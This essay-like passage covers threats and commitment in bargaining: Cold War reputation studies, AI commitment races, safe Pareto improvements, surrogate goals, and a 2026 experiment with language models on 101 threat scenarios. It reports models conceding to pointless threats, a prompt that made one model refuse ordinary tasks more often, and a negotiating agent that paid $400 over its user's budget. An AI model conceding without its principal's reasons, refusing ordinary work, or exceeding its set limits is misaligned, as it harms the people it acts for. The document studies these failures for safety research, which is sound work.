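The political scientist Daryl Press doubted it in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He compared two explanations of how leaders judge an opponent's threats, one based on whether the opponent kept its word in the past and the other on its present military power and interests. He studied German discussions of Britain and France before the Second World War, American and British discussions of Soviet threats to Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and American discussions during the Cuban crisis. The same opponents met repeatedly within a few years, so past behaviour should have been easy to remember.

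Press found that leaders talked mostly about power and interests. He argues that German assessments depended mainly on the military balance, even though Hitler told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were "little worms". Khrushchev had set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders did not take his threats less seriously as a result. Robert Kennedy's remark to Dobrynin fits this finding, because Kennedy expected Soviet retaliation in Europe despite Khrushchev's record of backing down there.

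Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a crisis is the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. A government that thinks its opponent will stand firm may never start a crisis, so reputation could have had most of its effect before the discussions that Press examined. Leaders may also infer an opponent's interests from its past behaviour, so a minister who talks only about interests may still be relying on reputation.

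They therefore used statistical records of military disputes between states to study which countries were challenged in the first place. Countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones, and countries that had stood firm were less likely to. This evidence is closer to the question that worried Nitze, but it isn't conclusive. Weakness may cause a country both to back down and to attract challengers, and researchers can adjust only for the kinds of weakness they can measure.

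More recent work suggests that both sides are partly right. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo showed people descriptions of countries in a dispute and varied many of their features at once. Respondents considered military capabilities and the stakes, but also each country's past behavior. Most were members of the public, who may not judge threats as a foreign minister would. Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that individual leaders acquire their own reputations, largely from what they say and do early in office. If she is right, Kennedy had reason to worry about Vienna, but a new president might not inherit all the damage to reputation from his predecessor's concessions.

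Hwang's model gives a reason for caution. Even without irrationally stubborn players, someone who accepts a poor offer reveals that she will accept it again, and worse offers follow. She may therefore reject a deal that would be good for her today.

In that model, accepting a demand is dangerous because of what the other side learns from it. Khrushchev learned that Kennedy would give up fifteen obsolete missiles to avoid a nuclear war, which he could have guessed. He had much less reason to conclude that Kennedy would give up Berlin.

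## Two AI negotiators that each lock in a 60% demand

Kennedy and Khrushchev could settle the missile crisis because neither had made it impossible to back down. Khrushchev feared reaching a point where neither side could. An AI system that bargains on someone's behalf might deliberately make itself unable to back down, and two such systems might do so at the same time.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) is a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that wants to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs. It gives a simple example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it, and neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Each locks in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same, so their demands total 120 per cent.

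To see why each AI might lock in a 60% demand, suppose the resource is worth 100 to either of them. If both lock in, their demands are incompatible and they fight, which leaves each with −100. If only one locks in, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both wait, they split the resource evenly and get 50 each.

| | Second AI waits | Second AI locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI waits | (50, 50) | (40, 60) |
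| First AI locks in 60 | (60, 40) | (−100, −100) |

Let *q* be the chance that the other AI locks in. Locking in brings 60(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, while waiting brings 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Locking in is therefore better if *q* is below 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. If each AI puts the chance at 5 per cent, both lock in, and each ends up 150 worse off than with an even split because it calculated correctly from a wrong estimate of what the other would do.

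The two negotiators are in a commitment race. A party that commits first, and can show that it has, gets better terms, so each has a reason to commit before it knows much about the other.

### Why software may be easier to bind

People struggle to make binding commitments. Schelling's house buyer had to make a bet with a third party before the seller would believe him, and the French never fully believed that an American president would start a nuclear war to defend Paris. A program, however, does what its code specifies, and another program may be able to read that code before they interact. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, mention blockchain contracts as a possible real case, since such a contract could make a payment that depends on what other people's contracts do.

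It is uncertain whether AIs will be able to commit this firmly. The other side has to know that the program it has read is the one that will act, and that its owner cannot switch it off if the talks go badly.

Readable code can also help people cooperate. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither owner can gain by sending a different program. But both players there prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they agree on which outcome to aim for. The two AIs could divide the resource in many ways without waste, and each wants a different one.

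Each AI could try to avoid deadlock by demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this exception is enough, because an AI that sees it in the other's commitment can make a high demand and wait for the exception to apply. An AI that expects this has a reason to leave the exception out.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists think that a well-designed agent has little to fear from other agents' commitments. Their argument starts from a disagreement about what it means to choose rationally. Causal decision theory tells the shopkeeper to compare what each act would cause from then on. Once the man with the brick is at the door, paying $30 costs her less than losing a $100 window, so the theory tells her to pay.

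Functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a procedure that other people may already have predicted. If the man came to her shop because he foresaw that she would pay, then the procedure that makes her pay also caused him to come. She should choose the output with the best results overall, including the effects of his predicting it. Under updateless decision theory, she should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned anything about her situation, even if she now knows that following it means he will break her window today.

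Both theories turn something like the policy test into a rule for acting. They also make formal commitments seem unnecessary, since an agent can do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Such an agent ignores whether the other side committed first and looks for a response that would make commitments of that kind a bad idea for the other side. It can find one by extending probabilistic acceptance from unfair offers to threats.

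One illustration uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who keeps going gets 5 if the other swerves. A crash costs both of them 100. The fair payoff is 2 each, which they can reach by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Suppose the opponent has bound itself to keep going. If the agent swerves with probability *p*, the opponent expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 if

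*p* < 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent.

So the agent swerves 97 per cent of the time. The opponent's expected payoff is then 1.85, less than it would have got by tossing the coin. An agent that never swerved would crash every time an opponent committed itself, rather than 3 per cent of the time.

The same method gives a limit of 93.75 per cent for the two AIs. If one of them accepts 40 in 93 per cent of the cases where it finds the other locked in, the other gets 48.8 on average, which is less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

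An agent like this concedes because of a threat, so its concession isn't principled. But the other side doesn't gain by threatening it, so it isn't capitulating either, at least towards anyone who knows its policy. The advice to an agent that doesn't know what the other side stands to gain or lose is not to give in at all, which is hard to follow when a crash means losing 100.

### Threats from something that cannot listen

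Nothing the other AI says can change a locked-in successor's demand, so bargaining with it is like bargaining with a stone that has a threat written on it. According to the argument above, an agent should treat the successor like any other threatener and yield slightly less often than would make the threat worthwhile.

A driver who swerves to avoid a rolling boulder isn't giving in to a threat, because the boulder can't change course in response to what she does. This seems to give anyone making a threat a reason to become just as unable to change course. They could remove their own ability to reconsider, or send a subordinate who has no authority to discuss terms. Companies do something similar when they leave an angry customer to argue with staff who cannot offer a refund.

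Defenders of the argument reply that the agent's response should depend on how the stone got there. If somebody made the stone, or turned himself into it, because he expected people to give way, then giving way rewards him, and the agent should respond to the stone as it would to its maker. This reasoning doesn't apply to a natural boulder, which has no maker to reward.

This applies the reasoning behind the no-interaction point to how the opponent came to be built as it is. By that standard the successor is a threat, because its maker removed its ability to compromise in order to make the other AI compromise.

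The reply works well if the agent knows why the other system refuses to compromise. But a threatener who builds such a system will probably hide the reason, and some systems will refuse only because a developer gave them a crude rule. The agent then can't tell which kind it faces, much like the tenant who can't tell a music lover from a profiteer.

### The threatener can reason the same way

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), makes an objection that would apply even if every agent knew exactly what it was facing. A target wants a policy of refusing no matter what the threatener does, because a sensible threatener will then leave it alone. But the threatener can equally want a policy of making its demand no matter what the target does, because a sensible target will then give in.

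| | Threatener adapts to the target | Threatener's demand is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Target adapts to the threatener | Either may end up giving way | Target gives way |
| Target's refusal is fixed | No threat | Conflict |

Someone who advises targets to lock in a refusal assumes that threateners will adapt. A target that accepts with some probability makes conflict much rarer, but it still needs threateners to look at its policy before they commit.

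If all highly capable agents came to reason alike, a fair agent could infer that its opponents would be fair too. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. They may have learned to bargain against different opponents, so different habits worked for them. They may also have to bargain over something important before they are especially good at bargaining, and a commitment race makes this more likely.

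The target also can't safely rely on the threatener to work out its best reply to the target's policy. The target did not choose its own policy as a reply to the threatener's, because it was afraid of being exploited, and the threatener may do the same.

Updateless agents have this problem too. Each ignores what it learns about the other's demand, because acting on that knowledge would weaken its position. In effect, the two choose at the same time, and each holds to its demand if it expected from the start that the other would back down. DiGiovanni accepts that an updateless agent can avoid foolish commitments, such as one it made only because it had not thought of an obvious compromise. But two agents can still end up in conflict through commitments that were reasonable given what each expected.

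A threatener may have expected its opponent to follow a different policy. Suppose an AI considering whether to lock in a 60 per cent demand thinks that some possible opponents always accept 40 when faced with a locked-in demand, and that the rest accept with a probability of 93 per cent. It will get 60 from the first group and an average of 48.8 from the others. If the first group makes up more than about 11 per cent of opponents, locking in beats an even split on average. So the AI locks in, and then meets an opponent from the second group. It would have done better on average to ask this opponent for half, but it has already locked in its demand.

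The defenders have a strong case that an agent can make threats unprofitable for anyone who understands its policy in time, while rarely having to fight, but they have not shown that threateners will understand it in time. They also lack a complete theory that implies these results. When a reader asked for a formal version, another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call it an open problem.

DiGiovanni's objection shows that the argument does not by itself favour targets over threateners, but it does not show that threats will be common. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand, which makes it safer to make. Targets might also have other advantages, such as being able to refuse together, like the twenty neighbours who would all be left in peace if none of them ever paid.

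### Making failure less costly

If some bargainers will make incompatible demands whatever anyone advises, they could still arrange for a failed negotiation to do less damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

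Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether these people could change their representatives' instructions so that everyone was certain to do at least as well as before, without anyone having to guess how the representatives would play.

Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could avoid the deaths by holding a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. But the countries would have to agree on the chances, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

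An arrangement like this does not require the parties to agree on what is fair, as Nash's solution or an even split would. It also leaves their demands as they were, which is why DiGiovanni considers the approach unusually robust. Telling an AI to demand less may expose it to exploitation, and telling it to demand more may cause a fight. (Surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something harmless, can also be safe Pareto improvements.)

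But preserving everyone's bargaining power also preserves power that comes from threats. If one country could win a war because it had spent years preparing to rob its neighbour, it keeps its good odds in the lottery. A safe Pareto improvement makes a dispute less destructive, but it doesn't determine who ought to give way.

### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original strategy but adds a way out if that strategy leads to conflict. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, agents A and B are negotiating over the values they will give a more powerful successor, and each sends a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50 per cent share. B's program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Without renegotiation, A's program refuses and B's triggers the device.

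Now suppose each agent puts its program inside a renegotiation program, which follows three steps:

1. It checks whether the other side has also sent a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both original strategies met.
3. If they would conflict, it proposes an outcome that is better for both. The programs carry out the proposal if they have both made the same one, and otherwise go back to their original strategies.

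Here both agents propose that each try to seize control without using a doomsday device. One of them may lose everything in the fight, but both prefer it to doomsday. A still demands 50 per cent and B 80.

The AIs that locked in 60 per cent could have used the same method. Each successor would still demand 60 per cent, but if the demands clashed, both would propose walking away. Each would then get 0 instead of −100.

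DiGiovanni and colleagues use these steps to argue that each agent has its own reason to join. The new program behaves exactly like the old one unless the other side proposes the same improvement, in which case both do better. An agent therefore cannot lose by switching, provided no opponent treats it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

However, the proposals have to match. If each AI proposes the fallback that suits it best, they will disagree over the fallback as they did over the resource. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this as a general weakness of safe Pareto improvements.

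### Which fallbacks are safe to offer?

To deal with this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, which may depend on the other side's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule agreed beforehand selects an outcome from the overlap. Each player still has to decide how many fallbacks to include, since a generous one may encourage the other side to hold out for it.

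They illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, there is no meeting. The first assistant could offer to settle any deadlock by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would be worth 2 to each person on average. But then the second assistant would have a reason to create a deadlock, because agreeing to slot 1 would be worth only 1 to its person.

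Slot 3 avoids this drawback because it gives the second person a payoff of 1, the same as agreeing to slot 1, so the second assistant gains nothing by holding out for it. The second assistant can offer slot 3 for the same reason. If both include it, the worst they can do is meet at slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. Under their assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each player.

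In the agenda, DiGiovanni describes this as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. "Fully" has to mean conceding everything the other side could have asked for. An AI that gave in to a demand for 60 per cent would keep 40, but its guaranteed minimum is 0, because in the efficient outcome it likes least, the other AI takes all 100. The result would let both AIs avoid the war, but it would not guarantee either of them any of the resource. The 2024 paper shows that players with some beliefs will not offer more than this minimum, so the result cannot guarantee a higher one in general.

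### What the result assumes

The proof depends on some strong conditions:

- Each program can read the other's code exactly and tell how it would have responded to different programs.
- The players submit their programs at the same time, without influencing each other's choice.
- Everyone knows what every outcome is worth to everyone else.
- No player expects to be punished for offering the extra fallback.
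- A player who expects to do equally well with or without the fallback includes it.

The condition about punishment is the most doubtful, even though the fallback never gives an opponent more than it would get by conceding. DiGiovanni now says that the paper's main algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't become more aggressive seems a simple repair, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm formally that it works.

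Some methods do not require readable code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching what the players do. For instance, a player might promise never to use a certain weapon. Or the players might promise to let the result of a first game, in which they only announce moves, decide what they do in the real one. Such promises would be easier to check, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that working out whether a suitable one exists can be computationally very hard.

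### Does cheaper conflict raise demands?

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if they make the same demands as before. But it may change their demands, just as good insurance may make a driver less careful. DiGiovanni acknowledges this problem.

Locking in a 60 per cent demand is worthwhile for each AI if the chance that the other does the same is below 1/15. If they have agreed to walk away with 0 instead of fighting, that threshold rises to 1/5. Suppose each AI puts the chance at 10 per cent. Without the agreement, both wait and each gets 50. The agreement makes conflict much less harmful, but it also leads both AIs to lock in their demands, so each gets 0.

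An AI may refuse an arrangement that rules out ruinous fights because it suspects the other AI would then raise its demands, even if the other AI would not. DiGiovanni imagines a well-meaning AI, Friendly, and a hostile one, Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a ruinous fight. If Clippy accepts the arrangement, Friendly can safely ask for more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

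DiGiovanni proposes two ways to define what such a promise should cover. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most opponents to have agreed to make conflict less damaging, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that this opponent had not agreed. The second condition would protect opponents who do not join, since they suffer the full damage of a clash. Researchers have not settled whether an agent needs to meet the second condition before others will want to join.

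These arrangements also have to be in place before the AI commits. An AI that has already bound its successor to demand 60 per cent and fight any refusal, with no provision for renegotiating, cannot add one later. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan to test whether AI models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements in this way. According to the agenda, researchers at the Center have so far formed an informal impression that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given plenty of background.

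## A language-model agent threatened with negative advertising

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat less destructive if it is carried out, much as two AIs can make a failed negotiation less destructive by agreeing to walk away instead of fighting. Suppose a company lets a language model negotiate for it, and a rival tells the model that it will spend $100 on negative advertising unless the company leaves a market. The company could have made its agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping the advertising. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refused and the rival burned the money, the company would lose nothing.

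Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named them the next year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so an extortionist can threaten to kill her. To avoid this, she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere 42.82 cm across ever exists. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. People can hardly change what they care about in this way, although Baumann wonders whether anger at flag burning works a little like a surrogate goal. He thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* later made it more general and rigorous.

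Burning money has an advantage over platinum spheres because it costs the rival exactly what the advertising would have cost. Suppose the advertising would lose the company $1,000 in sales, while leaving the market would cost the company $400 and bring the rival $600. Suppose also that the agent gives in a quarter of the time, and that the rival carries out its threat whenever the agent refuses.

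| Threat | Rival's average gain | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on negative advertising | $75 | $850 |
| Burn $100 | $75 | $100 |

The rival's average gain is 0.25 × 600 − 0.75 × 100 = 75 with either threat. The company is $750 better off if the rival threatens to burn money, because the company then loses only when its agent gives in.

### How often to give in

The rival does equally well with both threats only because the agent gives in to them equally often. If the agent ignored threats to burn money, the rival would go back to threatening negative advertising.

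The condition doesn't determine whether the agent should give in. A quarter of the time, the company still leaves a real market to stop someone else from destroying their own money. This is just as much capitulation as before, because the threat is the agent's only reason to concede and the rival profits from making it. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals do nothing about such losses, or about the risk that an extortionist uses the proceeds to become more powerful.

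He still considers it an advantage that surrogate goals work alongside any other measure against extortion. A company can give an agent a surrogate goal without first settling how the agent should respond to threats. Suppose the agent gives in only one time in ten. A rival would then lose $30 on average by making either threat, so a rival that understands the agent will leave the company alone. But a rival that has misjudged the agent may still make a threat. A threat to advertise would cost the company $940 on average, while a threat to burn money would cost it only $40. The surrogate goal saves the company more if the agent usually refuses, because rivals carry out their threats when it refuses.

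Baumann gives another reason to leave the rate of concession unchanged. A change that makes threats less profitable, such as a firm commitment to refuse, gives threateners a reason to punish whoever makes it. They would target what that person really cares about, to discourage the change. A change that makes threats more profitable attracts more of them. He therefore wants a surrogate goal to be as "threatener-neutral" as possible, making threats neither more nor less attractive. He also suggests adopting it before any tougher policy, so that punishment for the tougher policy is directed at the surrogate goal.

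But exact neutrality leaves the rival indifferent between the two threats, so it may keep threatening to advertise out of habit. In one variant, the agent therefore gives in slightly less often to the original threat. Suppose it gives in to 20 per cent of threats to advertise and still gives in to 25 per cent of threats to burn money. The rival then gains $40 on average by threatening to advertise and $75 by threatening to burn money, so it has a reason to switch. It also has no reason to punish the company, because it can still gain as much as before.

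The drawback is that some rivals will still threaten to advertise, perhaps because they have never heard of the surrogate goal. The agent will refuse them more often than it used to, which raises the company's average loss from such a threat from $850 to $880. The agent could instead give in slightly more often to threats of burning. That avoids the extra refusals but makes threatening the company more profitable.

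### What the rival has to believe

All of this depends on what the rival believes the agent cares about. If the rival thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff, it will threaten to advertise. The agent responds to that threat as it always did, so the company is neither better nor worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal.

The company could instead bluff by announcing that its agent hates to see money burned while secretly telling it to ignore threats to burn money. A rival that believed the announcement would make such threats and gain nothing, but one that saw through it would go back to threatening negative advertising. Because the company can gain from this lie, rivals would also find it hard to believe a truthful announcement about its agent's goals.

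An agent that really has the surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the goal can target it with threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Developers could also give an AI the goal from the start, and a rival might eventually be able to verify this by running an accurate simulation of the AI.

People usually learn what others care about by watching what they do. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a resulting tension between credibility and non-interference. A company wants its agent to ignore burning money in its ordinary work, since any effort spent saving other people's banknotes is wasted. But a rival watching the agent will see it protect the company's sales every day and never protect banknotes. The agent could waste some effort on banknotes to convince rivals that it cares about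 them, or its developers could find a way to make its goals visible.

An agent could avoid the waste by caring about burning money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat. It would then have to recognise threats, which Baumann notes are quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. So an agent with a surrogate goal still has to solve the problem of the music lover and the profiteer, at least roughly, every time somebody makes a demand.

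The rival may also know things that the agent does not. Suppose the negative advertising would bring it $30 of new business, so that carrying out the threat would cost it only $70. It now gains $97.50 on average by threatening to advertise, so it prefers that to threatening to burn money. To attract this rival to the burning threat, the agent would have to give in to that threat more than 28 per cent of the time, which would benefit every other rival too. The variant that gives in to the advertising threat only 20 per cent of the time would also work here, because it reduces this rival's gain from that threat to $64. But the agent doesn't know about the $30, so it has to guess how large a margin to leave. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically, assuming that only the threatener knows how much each threat would harm it through lost reputation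 or the reactions of others.

If the advertising would bring the rival $150 of new business, no surrogate goal could prevent it, because the rival would have no reason to burn $100 instead of making a $50 profit. The rival would want to advertise whatever the company did, so its message would be a warning in Schelling's sense.

A determined rival may threaten both to run the advertisements and to burn money. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal something that can grow without limit, so that a rival who wants to raise the stakes burns more money instead of adding advertisements. Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat affects several people. Alice's relatives also want her to live, and if each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere frightens only Alice. An extortionist who wants to pressure the whole family would still threaten to kill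 her. The relatives could choose related surrogate goals to match the overlap in what they really care about, but Baumann says it is unclear how people would coordinate on this.

Yudkowsky objects that the agent might not keep the surrogate goal. Once it hates seeing money burned, it has a reason to protect itself with a second surrogate goal, or to remove the first so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he isn't sure how to build this in. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of taking seriously any threat to burn money.

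DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already minds the burning has a reason not to provoke it. But if the company sets its demands first, knowing that a later surrogate goal will make conflict harmless, it has less reason to keep them moderate. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anybody.

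### The experiment with 101 threats

A team that included Oesterheld tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal, and published the results in April 2026. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person or organisation that the model is advising. People reviewed every scenario twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner called David unless he buys a listing in its online directory.

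Each scenario had three versions. In the ordinary version, the threatener would spend money on harming the target. In the surrogate version, it would burn the same amount. In the pointless version, it would waste the money on something that nobody in the story cared about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The pointless threats tested whether a model had learned to take any strange threat seriously.

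The researchers asked each model for its decision 20 times per scenario and used the share of answers in which it gave in as its probability of giving in. If a model refused to answer, they asked again.

They tried several ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- A single long prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the burning of money exactly like spending the same amount on harming its user.
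- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples of the desired answers. If it originally gave in to an ordinary threat two times in ten, the examples for the matching surrogate threat kept the same proportion.
- A three-step method first asked the model whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat costing the same amount. Then it answered the rewritten version with its usual instructions, as if nobody had mentioned burning.
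- A variation on the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision receives no information about the surrogate goal. This should make concession equivalence easier to achieve, because the model responds to what looks like an ordinary threat. The rewriting still has to keep everything else the same, including how likely the threatener is to be bluffing.

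The researchers fine-tuned only OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in April 2024. They trained it on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. It did better when trained on its own answers than on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

### Measuring the match

For each scenario, the researchers calculated the difference between the probability that the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and the probability that it gave in to the surrogate threat afterward. They squared these differences and averaged them over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

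With only 20 answers per version, chance alone produces a difference. A model that had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat would still show an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the error they expected from sampling. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the two rates are close.

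The researchers tested separately for side effects of the surrogate goal, because a model that aims to prevent money from being burned might, for example, waste its user's time campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios in which money might burn, on purpose or by accident, with no threat involved, and kept 1,216 after filtering. They then checked whether the surrogate goal changed how often the model tried to prevent the burning.

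| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, model reasons in writing first | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Single prompt, model answers at once | Much worse than the others | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

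Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely but changed behaviour more than the three-step method when nobody had made a threat. The researchers preferred the three-step method overall. It was weakest with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite the threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

Another goal was for the models to keep treating ordinary threats as before. Fine-tuning and the three-step method both did very well on this test, with estimated errors below zero, but the single prompt did badly. The first two methods generally did not make models give in to pointless threats more often, while the effect of the single prompt varied by model.

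The single prompt could also make models worse at unrelated work, which the researchers tested with general-knowledge and mathematics questions and 164 programming problems. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with the prompt, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while the similarly capable GPT-4 scored no lower. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. On a 654-question test of truthfulness, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

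To see whether the surrogate goal had changed the models' other values, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements expressing traits such as narcissism or a desire for power. The three-step method did not change the answers, but the single prompt changed a few and made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. Only 197 statements got valid answers from every model, so the test might have missed a small change.

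### Refusing everything and giving in to anything

The main results are encouraging, but two observations from early trials deserve at least as much attention. Both concern how models responded to threats before they had a surrogate goal.

Some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers were unsure whether this was a reasonable strategy. It makes concession equivalence trivial, because a model that refuses every ordinary threat only has to refuse every surrogate threat too. But the rival then has no reason to prefer burning money. If it wrongly expects the agent to give in, it may run the advertisements, and the company would lose $1,000 even with a perfectly implemented surrogate goal.

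Other models, including strong ones, had the opposite problem. They often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. A rival can exploit a company whose agent behaves like this by choosing a threat that costs very little to carry out. If the agent gives in a quarter of the time to a threat to spend $5 on baking a pizza, the rival gains about $146 on average, nearly twice what it would gain by threatening to advertise, and it loses at most $5 if the agent refuses. The agent in effect has a surrogate goal that nobody chose and that makes threats more attractive.

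The researchers suggest that models may rarely have seen a pointless threat in their training text. If a character in a story demands $100 and says he will otherwise bake nine extremely salty loaves, he probably has some reason to think the other person would mind. A model trained on stories might therefore take the threat seriously. This explanation is a plausible guess, but even if it is correct, it would not make the concession any wiser.

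The researchers rewrote the basic instructions to get behaviour varied enough to work with. They told models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, and gave examples of each. The experiment therefore shows that these models could transfer a pattern of concessions from one kind of threat to another, but not that the pattern was sensible or that a model without such instructions would tell a serious threat from a silly one.

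Some of the examples also treat hard bargaining as a threat. In one, an employee will join a competitor unless he gets a reasonable raise, and the instructions advise giving in if losing him would cost more than the raise. If he has a better job waiting, he is warning his employer, who may have a fair reason to pay him more. An agent that learned from this example would count the raise as yielding to a threat, and a model with a surrogate goal might then expect him to burn money instead of resigning.

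### What nobody has tested

Every surrogate threat came from scenarios GPT-4 had generated, not from a real rival, so the researchers could not find out whether someone who wanted a concession would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to burn money. They suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

They also note that ordinary threats won't always have a clear surrogate version. A company threatened with negative advertising might stay in the market and pay for positive advertising to limit the damage. If the rival burns $100 instead, the agent has nothing to counter, so the equivalent response is unclear. A real threat may also draw in a third party who is indifferent to burning money.

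No one appears to have published a test of surrogate goals on models released in 2026 either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes early work on whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and an unfinished benchmark of how well models understand and reason about such improvements. Neither repeats the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations old, and newer models may be better at recognising a pointless threat or more inclined to refuse every threat. The three-step method needs no fine-tuning, so it would be fairly easy to try on a current model, starting by measuring how often the model gives in to the pizza threat.

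## AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people

When a language model negotiates for a company, it spends the company's money and can commit the company to terms that nobody there has read. The experiment with 101 threats put models in invented scenarios. Other researchers have let models run a real shop, trade second-hand goods for their colleagues and bargain with one another in large simulated markets. Most of the pressure on the models in these settings came from people and other agents that kept asking or made false claims, rather than from threats.

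### Bargaining with someone else's money

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it bargains for. The agent's reason for making a concession has to be one the principal would accept. If a shopkeeper's agent pays $35 for a ladder because similar ladders sell for that much, she can see why it agreed to the price. But if it pays $35 because the seller sounded disappointed, it is using her money to be generous to the seller.

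The agent often has to guess what its principal would accept. The instructions in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) told models to assume that a user had typical human values if they knew nothing more about the user. That is a reasonable way to guess whether someone minds losing customers, but it helps little in guessing what they would pay for a phone. An agent may also ignore a limit it has been given. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that was buying an iPhone for someone who hoped to spend $500. The agent agreed to $900, which was less than the usual price of $1,000 but $400 over budget.

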